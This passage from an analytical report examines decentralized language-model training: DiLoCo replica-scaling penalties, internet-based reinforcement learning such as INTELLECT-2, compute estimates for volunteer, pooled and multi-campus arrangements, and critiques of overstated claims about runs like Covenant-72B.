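2. The number of tokens grew in step with N, so the compute C grew with N², and the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.0477.
3. If splitting a run multiplies the loss by r, making up for it takes r^(1/0.0477) times as much compute.
4. With eight replicas and 335 million parameters, r was 1.020, which gives a factor of about 1.5.
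5. If every eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5, then 10,000 replicas, which is 8 to the power of 4.43, cost 1.5^4.43, or about 6.

The answer depends heavily on the starting point. At 2.4 billion parameters, r was 1.011, so the penalty for eight replicas was only 1.25-fold, and the same extrapolation gives a 2.7-fold penalty for 10,000. A single formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their model sizes and replica counts implies a penalty of almost 9-fold.

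The last step is the most doubtful, because it extrapolates a pattern seen with at most eight replicas to more than a thousand times as many. DiLoCo divides each batch among the replicas, and Covenant-72B's batch, with 20 participants, contained 3,840 sequences of text. A batch that size could not give ten thousand replicas even one sequence each, so something else about the training would have to change. Epoch AI calls its extrapolation naive, and it gives reason to expect a substantial penalty but does not measure its size.

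### Results from 2026 with up to 128 replicas

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this range in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* They trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas and a 512-million-parameter model with up to 64. By their count, earlier studies had stopped at 16 to 20 replicas. The table converts their DiLoCo losses into compute penalties using the exponent from step 2. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from a different set of models and data.

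| Replicas | Epoch AI's rule | DiLoCo, 178 million parameters | DiLoCo, 512 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 32 | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 64 | 2.3-fold | 8.8-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 128 | 2.6-fold | 24-fold | Not tested |

The rule matches the results at eight replicas, but beyond that it increasingly underestimates how much worse training gets. With these small models, standard DiLoCo already did worse at 64 replicas than the rule predicts for several thousand.

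Better ways of computing or combining the updates remove much of the excess loss. Horoi and colleagues propose IsoLoCo, which rescales the averaged update so that a few dominant directions don't outweigh the rest. At 128 replicas, it cut the excess loss from 16.5 to 9.7 percent. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) changed the optimizer that each replica uses between exchanges. With 96 replicas of a 512-million-parameter model, the loss exceeded that of ordinary training by 12 percent when the replicas used AdamW, the usual optimizer, 7.7 percent with the newer Muon, 4.4 percent with SOAP and 2.1 percent with SPlus.

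Those percentages compare each optimizer with itself, which makes SPlus look better than it should, because it was worse than SOAP in ordinary training. A developer with one large cluster would presumably choose SOAP. Compared with SOAP in ordinary training, SPlus with 96 replicas was 3.9 percent worse, a penalty of about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's rule gives 2.4-fold for 96 replicas, so the best methods of late 2026 come close to the rule, unlike standard DiLoCo, which misses it by a wide margin.

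Belilovsky and colleagues also found that faster links would not have solved the problem. Even when 64 replicas synchronized after every step, AdamW had most of the drop in quality that it had with 30 steps between exchanges. This happens because each replica computes a noisy gradient from only a small part of the batch, and AdamW rescales that gradient before it is averaged with the others. Much of the noise that remains after averaging lies in directions where the loss is especially sensitive to small errors, whereas SOAP and SPlus spread the noise more evenly.

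Ordinary data parallelism avoids this by averaging the gradients before running the optimizer. A multi-campus run with enough fiber can do the same, so it can add sites without incurring the penalty. Pools and volunteer networks usually can't, because they would have to communicate at every step. Two of their best remedies, SOAP and SPlus, also store extra matrices for every layer, which is easy for a cluster that spreads them over many chips but hard for a server that can barely hold its copy of the model. IsoLoCo needs hardly any more memory than DiLoCo, so it may suit small members better.

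Methods that overlap communication with computation can also get worse as replicas are added. In *LACCO* (2026), one such method, Eager DiLoCo, nearly matched DiLoCo when training a 134-million-parameter model with two replicas, but with 16 its loss was nearly 10 percent higher. The paper's own method stayed within about 1 percent of DiLoCo's loss. A technique that works well between two campuses may therefore work poorly in a pool of 16 servers, even though both use replicas in the same way.

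All of these experiments used models at least 140 times smaller than Covenant-72B. Larger models had smaller penalties in every comparison, so the penalties in the table are probably too high for a model of that size. But no one knows by how much, and how well a pool with hundreds of members would work depends on that amount.

A large developer can choose its number of replicas more freely. In Google's simulations of hardware failures among 1.2 million chips, going from 8 replicas to 16 raised the share of useful work from 88 to 93 percent, a relative gain of about 6 percent. By Epoch AI's rule, the same doubling carries a compute penalty of about 14 percent, which would outweigh the gain. The gain is also less certain than the simulations suggest, since *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes real deployments of only thousands of chips.

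### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning puts much less load on the network, because nodes can generate attempts at a task without communicating with one another. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is around 40 kilobytes, which a home internet connection can upload in a few milliseconds.

For INTELLECT-2, the largest run of this kind over the internet, contributors to Prime Intellect's network supplied about 800 nodes that generated attempts at problems. A program scored each attempt against others for the same problem, and separate training nodes adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely. If all the attempts at a problem scored the same, the system discarded them because the model could learn nothing from them. Discarding them shifted even more of the work to the generating nodes.

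INTELLECT-2's nodes did not have to wait for one another, because the training was asynchronous. According to Epoch AI, nodes in such runs often generate attempts with a model that is two to five updates old while newer weights are still being sent. The weights are by far the largest thing to send. At 16 bits per parameter, INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model is 512 gigabits, which takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. But the weights only travel toward the nodes, which suits home connections because they usually download much faster than they upload.

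Memory is still an obstacle, although a smaller one. Generating text requires the weights but not the gradients or the optimizer's averages, so a node needs about an eighth of the memory that training takes. For INTELLECT-2, that was 64 gigabytes, more than any ordinary gaming card has. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, it would be 145 gigabytes. Many of INTELLECT-2's 800 nodes must have had datacenter chips, several cards or a compressed version of the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the technical report, presents the training as globally decentralized, but it is probably better evidence about pooled servers than about gaming PCs.

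Kryś and colleagues cite disappointing later tests, so whether the training improved the model is in dispute. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, so even a flawless run might have added little, and small differences between tests could hide a small gain. Running on 800 nodes showed that the system worked as a network, but not that it would produce the same training results as a single cluster.

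INTELLECT-3 was trained in a single cluster, so its success can only show that Prime Intellect's training recipe works there, not that it works on a scattered network. Epoch AI nevertheless expects that success to lead to larger decentralized runs.

### Which results carry over

Results tend to carry over easily to hardware with more memory and faster links, but poorly to hardware with less memory and slower links. In the table, "none needed" means that the case can be settled with simple arithmetic.

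| Result | From | To | Does it carry over? | Experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging gradients at every step | Multi-campus runs | Pooled clusters and volunteer networks | No, for large models, because the links are too slow | None needed |
| DiLoCo with a few large replicas | Multi-campus runs | Pooled clusters, and the reverse | Yes, up to about 10 billion parameters; probably beyond | Train one 70-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, in one cluster and as eight replicas |
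| SparseLoCo with a full replica on each node | Pooled clusters | Volunteer networks | No, above about 1.5 billion parameters for a 24-gigabyte card | None needed |
| SparseLoCo between groups of machines that share a replica | Pooled clusters | Volunteer networks | Doubtful | Train a model of at least 10 billion parameters on several groups of home computers, with and without the compression |
| Good quality with dozens of replicas | Small research models | Large pools | Doubtful | Train a 10-billion-parameter model with 8, 64 and 512 replicas and compare each with the best conventional run |
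| Continuing after hardware failures | Multi-campus runs | Pooled clusters | Probably | Run a pool of separately owned clusters with different chips, and let members leave without notice |
| Splitting a model and compressing its activations | Volunteer networks | Pooled clusters | Yes for the connections; doubtful for quality | Train a split 100-billion-parameter model on at least a trillion tokens, alongside an unrestricted model |
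| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Pooled clusters | Volunteer networks and multi-campus runs | Yes, wherever a node can hold the model; the gain in quality is doubtful | Repeat INTELLECT-2's training in one cluster, from the same starting model and with the same problems |

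## How much computing power each arrangement can gather

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of hardware, more than of bandwidth, would keep training over the internet behind the frontier. It treated volunteer networks and pooled clusters as one group and estimated that the compute used in their largest runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. The largest internet runs still used roughly 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, and Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

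The time needed to catch up follows from the two growth rates:

1. In a year, internet runs grow 20-fold and frontier runs 5-fold, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4.
2. After t years, a 1,000-fold gap has shrunk to 1,000 / 4ᵗ.
3. The gap closes when 4ᵗ = 1,000, so t = log 1,000 / log 4, or about 5 years.

Epoch AI itself estimates five and a half years, probably because it started from a slightly larger gap. For example, Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience, a gap that would take 5.4 years to close. On either estimate, internet runs would catch up around 2031.

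By then, five years of 5-fold annual growth would have taken the frontier from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, some 30 times what the 10-gigawatt network imagined by Epoch AI could do in 100 days. Internet runs would have to grow about three million-fold to reach that size. Both trends will almost certainly end before then, so a forecast depends less on past growth than on how much hardware each arrangement can gather.

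### What the 20-fold trend measures

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in decentralized training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, with the largest runs using up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The first runs therefore took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 can do in less than an hour.

Early collaborations ran largely on computers that individual participants brought, while the recent records were set on datacenter servers. The compute figures below again use six operations per parameter per token, except the Pluralis-8B figure, which is the total its developers reported.

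| Run | Year | Main hardware | Approximate compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | Datacenter servers | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 2025 | Datacenter servers | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Node0-7.5B | 2025 | Volunteers' graphics cards, some rented | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Covenant-72B | 2025–26 | Datacenter servers | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | Volunteers' and Pluralis' machines | 3.1 × 10²² |
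| Pluralis-13B | 2026 | Volunteers' and Pluralis' machines | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

Growth is slower for each kind of hardware when the two are counted separately. If the trend began with volunteer runs, as seems likely, the volunteer record grew about 1,600-fold up to Node0-7.5B, or roughly 5-fold a year. Including all of Pluralis-8B raises that to 7- or 8-fold a year. Home computers did at most a quarter of the work on Pluralis-8B, and including only that share gives about 6-fold. These rates are rough, but all are far below 20-fold a year.

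Pooled clusters have not kept up the 20-fold pace either. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 16 months later, a growth rate of just under 5-fold a year. Internet runs have therefore grown about as fast as the frontier since they moved to servers.

The move from home computers to pooled clusters gave the combined trend a large boost, because a server with eight B200s has about 100 times the theoretical speed of a top gaming card such as the RTX 4090. A project can make that move only once, and a volunteer network would become a set of pooled clusters if it did. The 20-fold trend is therefore an unreliable forecast for volunteer networks, because part of the growth came from replacing home computers.

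Organizers don't always want a bigger run, either. Nous Research and Prime Intellect both set records for training over the internet and then put their effort into something else. After Consilience, Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced that the company's network would train several new models in parallel, moving "from provability to performance". Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

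### The gap at the end of 2026

If the 20-fold trend had continued, the record for training over the internet would now be at least 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest documented internet run is still Covenant-72B, which used less than a tenth of that. Its organizers announced it on 10 March 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz.

A single donor has since given an open project five times as much computing power as Covenant-72B used. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that began in September and was due to finish on 1 December, using computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model has 23 billion active parameters, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A group that wants an open model rather than shared ownership may find one generous donor more easily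 than a hundred participants.

The frontier is harder to measure because developers disclose little. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. But its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute is growing 5-fold a year. Grok 4 was released almost a year and a half before that update, so the trend implies a frontier run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

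The hardware for such a run exists. Because AI chips differ so much, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At 30 percent of theoretical speed, it could do about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. This estimate doesn't show whether its owner, SpaceXAI, has used the whole site for one run.

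Covenant-72B used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest known run and about 10,000 times less than the run that the trend implies. If the 10,000-fold gap shrank 4-fold a year, closing it would take 6.6 years, which moves the projected catch-up date from 2031 to 2033. At the rate pooled clusters have grown since 2024, the gap would never close.

### Folding@home and Bitcoin as yardsticks

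Epoch AI judged how far training over the internet could grow by comparing it with the largest volunteer computing project, with the Bitcoin network and with the world's stock of AI chips. It concluded from the first two comparisons that the largest training networks could expand 30- to 3,000-fold.

The result depends on how fast the largest network was. Epoch AI puts the effective speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed, the network would have done about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 80-day run, 13 times the amount used to train Covenant-72B. The run's size and length imply an average speed of 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch AI's figure is probably a theoretical speed, because 24 servers with eight B200s each have a theoretical 8-bit speed of almost exactly 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

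| Yardstick | Arrangement it resembles | Speed (FLOP per second) | Multiple of Epoch AI's 9 × 10¹⁷ | Multiple of Covenant-72B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | Volunteer network | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 | 35 |
| AI site costing as much as Bitcoin's equipment | Pooled industrial sites | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 400 | 5,000 |
| All 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 | Mostly large companies' datacenters | 9 × 10²¹ | 10,000 | 130,000 |

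Epoch AI's own figure for the largest network implies room for 3- to 400-fold growth, not the stated 30- to 3,000-fold. The stated range fits much better with Covenant-72B's slower speed. Epoch AI may have used a different starting point for the range, since it names Prime Intellect's network when giving it.

Epoch AI also overestimates how long this growth could last. Assuming that runs will last longer, it estimates that there is room for 50 to 5,000 times more compute, enough for 3 to 6 years of growth at the current rate. But at the current rate of 20-fold a year, runs would use up that room in 1.3 to 2.8 years. Using the wrong rate would explain the discrepancy, because 3 to 6 years is correct for 4-fold annual growth, which is how fast the gap is closing rather than how fast the runs are growing.

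A more serious problem is that one end of the range comes from a volunteer network, Folding@home, and the other from Bitcoin's paid industrial sites, so the range shouldn't be read as an estimate of what a volunteer network could gather.

At its peak, Folding@home was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. In 100 days at that speed, it could have done 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as it took to train GPT-4. But each machine worked on its own piece of a protein simulation and could return the result hours later. Machines training a model together usually have to exchange results more often, so the same machines would get less training done than the peak speed suggests.

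Graphics cards have improved since 2020. Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs averaged at most 9 trillion operations per second each. An RTX 4090 would manage about 33 trillion if it reached 20 percent of its theoretical speed, as the middle stages of Pluralis-8B did. With 280,000 such cards, a volunteer network could do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. This is the highest estimate that the Folding@home precedent can reasonably support, and it assumes that thousands of times as many machines would take part as Pluralis has ever used at once, and that people would care as much about a language model as they did about a pandemic.

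The Bitcoin figure is based on cost, because mining machines can't train a model. Epoch AI took one mining company's estimate that it costs $30 million to add an exahash per second (a unit of mining speed) and multiplied it by the network's 943 exahashes per second, which gives about $28 billion. It rounded this to $30 billion and assumed the same sum would pay for a one-gigawatt AI site capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run.

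The same money now buys more computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $31.2 billion and its computing capacity on 1 November 2026 at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

Bitcoin is an optimistic precedent for how much computing power pooled clusters could gather. A Bitcoin mining machine can only mine, so its owner will keep it running as long as it earns more than the electricity costs. The owner of an AI chip can rent it to someone else, so a pool has to offer at least as much as the highest-paying customer, and some of the customers renting chips in 2026 are very rich.

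### Who owns the world's AI chips

The stock of 15.7 million H100-equivalents seems to leave plenty for a pool, since the largest sites in late 2025 held less than 2 percent of it. Epoch AI suggested that a significant fraction of the stock could be idle for long periods, though it doubted that anyone could use all of that idle capacity for one run.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts dedicated AI accelerators that have reached customers, and it draws its NVIDIA estimates from sales of datacenter products, which exclude gaming cards. The figure therefore leaves out volunteers' gaming PCs and isn't a measure of how much computing power a volunteer network could gather.

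Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold in 2025. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions are growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chipmakers would sell about 34 million more in 2026, for a total of about 54 million. If chips take three months to install, about 42 million would be running at the end of 2026.

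Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If the five companies' share has stayed the same, everyone else owns about 12 million of the H100-equivalents now running.

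That would be enough for many frontier runs, but "everyone else" includes SpaceXAI, Chinese technology companies and large cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The leading developers already use many of these chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Other companies used much of the rest to recommend videos, run open models, generate images or do biology research. A pool would have to persuade them to divert chips from useful work.

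Large AI datacenters typically draw 60 to 80 percent of their maximum power, partly because of idle time and maintenance, according to Epoch AI. A pool could in principle use the idle hours, but they are scattered and hard to predict. They therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which a machine can generate a few attempts at a task and leave the pool, better than a training run that needs each server for months.

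### What a pool could rent

A group that owns no chips can try to rent them. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a review of GPU rental companies for the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in September that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). This probably means that providers have no large blocks of recent chips left to offer, since Macrocosmos managed to rent 48 older A100s for Orion-100B.

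Prices also support this. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 percent in 2026. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, counting only Colossus 1. Renting eight B200s for $50 an hour, the mid-2026 price that Cruz gives, costs about $2.75 per H100-equivalent per hour. A large developer may therefore be willing to pay as much as twice the price of a typical Covenant-class server for the same computing power.

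Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while the servers in Covenant-72B would have cost about $2.4 million to rent for the entire run. At $50 an hour per server, a pool would need about $120 million to rent a thousand such servers for 100 days. A well-funded startup or a government could afford that, but any provider with a thousand free servers could probably get a better offer than the pool's.

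A pool could still grow despite the shortage. Nanos and colleagues now track 323 rental companies, up from 209 in the previous edition, and gave medals to only 19 of them. Companies with small clusters or poor service are less attractive to a leading developer and might be more willing to join a pool. A pool can also use clusters that are each too small for a large run and that a single customer would find awkward to combine.

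Shortages in this market can also end. If demand for AI fell while companies were still installing chips, a pool could rent thousands of servers cheaply or persuade their owners to accept tokens as payment. Its best chance of a much larger training run may therefore come when investors have lost interest in AI, although its tokens might well have lost value by then too.

Public supercomputers are partly outside this market, because governments give researchers time on them instead of selling it to the highest bidder. The 384 JUPITER chips in EUROPA's experiments did about 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 100 days they could do almost 9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Covenant-72B's training took. If three countries each contributed 5,000 similar chips for 100 days, the combined total could be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

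### A range for each arrangement

The estimates below are for a 100-day run on hardware that exists at the end of 2026, and they would rise in proportion for longer runs. The lower end is roughly what each arrangement has already managed, or could devote to one run without much difficulty. The upper end would require a large but plausible effort, and the last column gives an extreme case.

| Arrangement | Range (FLOP) | What the upper end assumes | Extreme case (FLOP) |
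|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer network | 2 × 10²² to 3 × 10²⁴ | 10,000 recent gaming cards at once | 8 × 10²⁵, with Folding@home's turnout |
| Pooled clusters | 6 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 servers with eight B200s each, or three national clusters | 5 × 10²⁷, with $30 billion of new equipment |
| Multi-campus run | 3 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ | 80 percent of one large developer's known sites | 5 × 10²⁸, with 10 gigawatts of power, probably around 2030 |

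For volunteers, the lower end is what the home computers in Pluralis-8B could have done in 100 days, using the most generous estimate of their share. The upper end assumes 10,000 cards, each again reaching 20 percent of an RTX 4090's theoretical speed, and a solution to the problem that stopped Pluralis from using more than about 60 outside machines at once. A thousand cards would provide 3 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than Covenant-72B took.

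The upper estimate for pooled clusters assumes 1,000 servers, each working as fast as those in Covenant-72B. Together they would provide about 18,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.15 percent of the chips not held by the five largest owners. Enough chips exist, so the limits are the rent and the loss of quality from running a thousand replicas. By Epoch AI's rule, running that many would waste about three-quarters of the compute. Three national clusters would avoid most of that waste.

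The estimate for multi-campus runs is based on Google's sites. Epoch AI lists 15 that were running or due to start by the fall of 2026, with about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in total. The largest has about 310,000, so linking all 15 could give Google about seven times as much computing power as its largest campus alone. The range assumes that Google would devote between 25 and 80 percent of the total to one run and use it at 30 percent of theoretical speed. Many of the chips serve customers, however, and Google has not said that it can link all 15 sites for training.

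Even at the upper end, Google would do little more computation across linked campuses than SpaceXAI could do at Colossus 2 alone. So at the end of 2026, linking campuses mainly helps developers whose chips are spread across several sites.

A single site could soon be too small for the largest training runs. The computing power of the largest site has been growing 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than frontier training compute, and Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If training compute kept growing 5-fold a year, the largest run in late 2027 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI had expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to set the record after next. In October it cut the site's projected size from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million, at which the site could do less than half of that run in 100 days. A developer that wanted to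 stay on the trend would have to train for much longer or link several campuses.

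## How mixing the arrangements distorts forecasts and policy claims

On late-2026 hardware, a very large pool could do about 13 times as much computing as a very large volunteer network, and one big developer's linked campuses could do over 200 times as much as the pool. Using evidence about one arrangement to draw conclusions about another can therefore lead to errors of orders of magnitude. Investors, journalists and policy researchers have all confused the three, partly because they call them all "decentralized".

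### Covenant-72B as a modern Folding@home

Nine days after Covenant-72B was announced, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya brought it up with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on the podcast Palihapitiya co-hosts (All-In, *Jensen Huang LIVE*, 2026). Palihapitiya described a 4-billion-parameter model that "random people" had trained with their excess computing power, each taking a little share. Huang agreed and called it "our modern version of folding at home".

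That description fits a volunteer network much better than it fits Covenant-72B. The model was 18 times larger than Palihapitiya said. Participants needed a server with eight B200s or the equivalent, and each held a complete copy of the model. A server that contributed throughout also did a large share of the work, about 6 percent, whereas the average GPU in Folding@home did about one 300,000th. Huang was responding to what Palihapitiya had just said, so his reply is not independent evidence about the hardware.

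Anyone with a suitable server could join Covenant-72B, and the organizers had to cope with strangers who came and went. Folding@home is a reasonable precedent for that, but a poor guide to how such a network grows, because Folding@home grew by asking people to donate time on machines they already had. For Covenant-72B's network to reach Folding@home's peak speed, about 600 servers would have to contribute at once, and renting them for 80 days would cost nearly $60 million at mid-2026 prices.

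The remark was soon read more broadly. Gill (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Calls Bittensor Modern ‘Folding@Home’*, reported that the token of Bittensor, the network that hosted the run, had passed $300 for the first time since November, and attributed the rise to Huang's support for decentralized approaches to AI. But Palihapitiya had asked about open models and decentralized computing together. In his longer answer, Huang said that the world needs both open and proprietary models, but he didn't discuss whose machines should train them.

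Noda goes further in *Bittensor's 72B DeepSeek Moment*, a post on BlockEden.xyz's blog, saying that the contributors used "commodity GPUs and regular home internet connections" without a datacenter. A server with eight B200s costs at least $240,000 and can draw about 14 kilowatts, more than ten average American homes. A typical home connection would take over four minutes to upload one compressed update, while Lidin and colleagues report that participants finished all their communication in 70 seconds. An enthusiast could conceivably keep such a server in a garage with a very fast connection, but it would hardly be commodity equipment.

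Noda also says the compression method made it possible to synchronize thousands of nodes, although Covenant-72B never combined more than 20 updates at a time. Noda is more careful about quality, and points out that the model matches one Meta released in 2023 rather than a current one. The run is good evidence that strangers can pool datacenter-grade servers, but it barely supports the claim that households could have trained the same model.

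### Outside one datacenter or outside all of them

Noda's phrase "without a single data center" can mean that the participants used no datacenter at all, or several instead of one. The second is much easier to achieve. IBTimes UK's *From Centralised Data Centers to Decentralised AI Training* is similarly ambiguous when it credits DiLoCo with making training viable "outside controlled data-center environments". The article cites open-source implementations that trained language models over standard internet connections.

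OpenDiLoCo, an early implementation of this kind, and INTELLECT-1 used ordinary internet connections, but only to join datacenter servers. Both showed that a developer can do without the fast wiring that normally connects servers in a datacenter, but they still needed chips, a power supply and cooling that an ordinary home lacks.

In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), Brukhman sees a network of independent contributors "training frontier-scale models outside any corporate data center" as a third competitor in AI, alongside the United States and China. Brukhman believes that this network is closing the gap faster than either country.

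No documented run fits that description. Covenant-72B, the largest run over the internet, used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, and its servers were probably mostly in datacenters. Pluralis-8B came closer to avoiding datacenters, but it used about 15 times less compute than Covenant-72B and depended on Pluralis' own machines.

Epoch AI's 20-fold growth rate for internet runs mixes volunteers' computers with datacenter servers, so it is not good evidence for Brukhman's claim about the gap. Pools alone have grown no faster than the frontier since 2024. Volunteer networks have grown somewhat faster, but from a much lower starting point. Pluralis-8B used about 1/160,000 of the compute that the trend implies for a frontier run in late 2026. Even if their compute grew 8-fold a year, volunteer networks would need about 25 years to catch up.

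Brukhman also has money at stake. Brukhman founded and runs CoinFund, a venture capital firm that specializes in blockchain companies, and the firm's podcast, Mined with CoinFund, calls Pluralis one of its portfolio companies. Fortune's (2025) coverage of the investment described the backers as willing to bet even on a long shot. CoinFund profits if other people believe Pluralis will succeed. An investor may still understand the technology better than most critics do, and the growth figures would be just as unconvincing from someone with nothing to gain.

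Brukhman's summary also presents decentralized training as the only solution to an economic problem facing China's open models, presumably the difficulty of paying for models that anyone can use for free. Volunteers' idle computers could reduce that cost, but a pool of rented servers can't, because somebody still has to pay the rent. Bittensor pays participants in tokens, but Noda cites an estimate by the research firm Pine Analytics that Chutes, the network's largest project, received about $52 million a year in tokens and earned at most $2.4 million from customers. Chutes runs models rather than training them, so the comparison is only suggestive. Open projects can also find funding elsewhere, as Marin, a 535-billion-parameter model, did by training on donated computing power.

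### How many home computers would match a frontier run

In June 2026 Brukhman made a related argument, which Live Bitcoin News reported: enough commodity GPUs exist worldwide to compete with large companies on frontier training, and the obstacle is a lack of suitable algorithms. The first part is plausible. The number of RTX 4090s needed to match Grok 4 in 100 days, at a realistic 33 trillion operations per second each, works out as follows:

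1. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100 days contain 8.64 million seconds.
2. The network would therefore have to do about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.
3. Dividing by 33 trillion gives about 1.8 million cards, all running at once.

Matching a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size implied for late 2026, would take about 18 million cards running for three months. Gamers probably own that many, although most of their cards are slower. But Folding@home attracted only 280,000 GPUs during a pandemic, and Pluralis never used many more than 60 outside machines at once. A better algorithm could raise Pluralis' limit, but that would not by itself get 18 million people to take part.

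Most of the teams that Brukhman credits with working on the problem used datacenter chips for their largest runs, though Pluralis is a partial exception. Their progress is therefore mainly evidence about pooled clusters and doesn't establish what gaming PCs could do.

Estimates that count PCs instead of graphics cards are even less reliable, because a PC without a good graphics card adds very little computing power. Folding@home's volunteers contributed 4.8 million CPUs, the general-purpose processors that every computer has, as well as GPUs. Kryś and colleagues calculate that the GPUs supplied about 94 percent of the project's computing power. By those figures, the average GPU supplied about 270 times as much as the average CPU. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take almost two billion such CPUs.

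The units can also mislead. Folding@home peaked at about 2.4 exaFLOP (2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations) per second. One H100 has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 2,400 of them would match Folding@home on paper. Suppose someone estimated the combined speed of a country's home PCs at 2 exaFLOP per second and equated it with 2 million H100s. The H100 count would be about a thousand times too high, and a network only as fast as a modest cluster would look like a rival to a leading AI company.

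Mixing the arrangements can distort claims about electricity in a similar way. Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run gives good reason to think that a large developer could get around local power shortages by spreading its datacenters out. Homes are also spread out and already connected to the grid, but training on home hardware would greatly increase the total demand for power. Doing the same amount of computing in the same 100 days would take about 175 million RTX 4090s, each of which can draw 450 watts. The cards alone would use 79 gigawatts, about eight times as much as the datacenters.

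### The 5,000-year estimate and other reasons for dismissal

Mixing the arrangements can also make long-distance training look hopeless. Epoch AI's estimate that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take 5,000 years is correct on its assumptions:

1. DeepSeek-V3's training used 14.8 trillion tokens. In batches of 63 million, that makes about 235,000 updates.
2. For each update, a node sends and receives a number for each of the 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, that is about 43 terabits in total.
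3. At 60 megabits per second, one exchange takes about 8.3 days.
4. Multiplying 235,000 by 8.3 days gives about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

Epoch AI uses the figure to explain why developers need methods such as DiLoCo, not to dismiss internet training. On the same assumptions, a home connection could synchronize a model of only about 600 million parameters in ten minutes. The estimate is misleading when applied to other connections or to methods that communicate less. The table repeats the calculation for faster links and for INTELLECT-1's settings, under which servers exchanged 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. It covers only the time needed to send the data.

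| Link | 32-bit exchange at every step | 8-bit exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Typical home upload (60 megabits per second) | 5,300 years | 13 years |
| Good internet connection (500 megabits per second) | 640 years | 1.6 years |
| Core Automation's link between clusters (25 gigabits per second) | 13 years | 12 days |
| Epoch AI's proposed fiber ring (6 petabits per second) | 28 minutes | 4 seconds |

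On the fiber ring, signal delay would matter more than bandwidth. It would add about an hour and a half to the whole run if the nodes exchanged updates at every step. The bottom row therefore poses no obstacle to a multi-campus run, and the third row poses little obstacle to a pool of large clusters that can accept some loss of quality.

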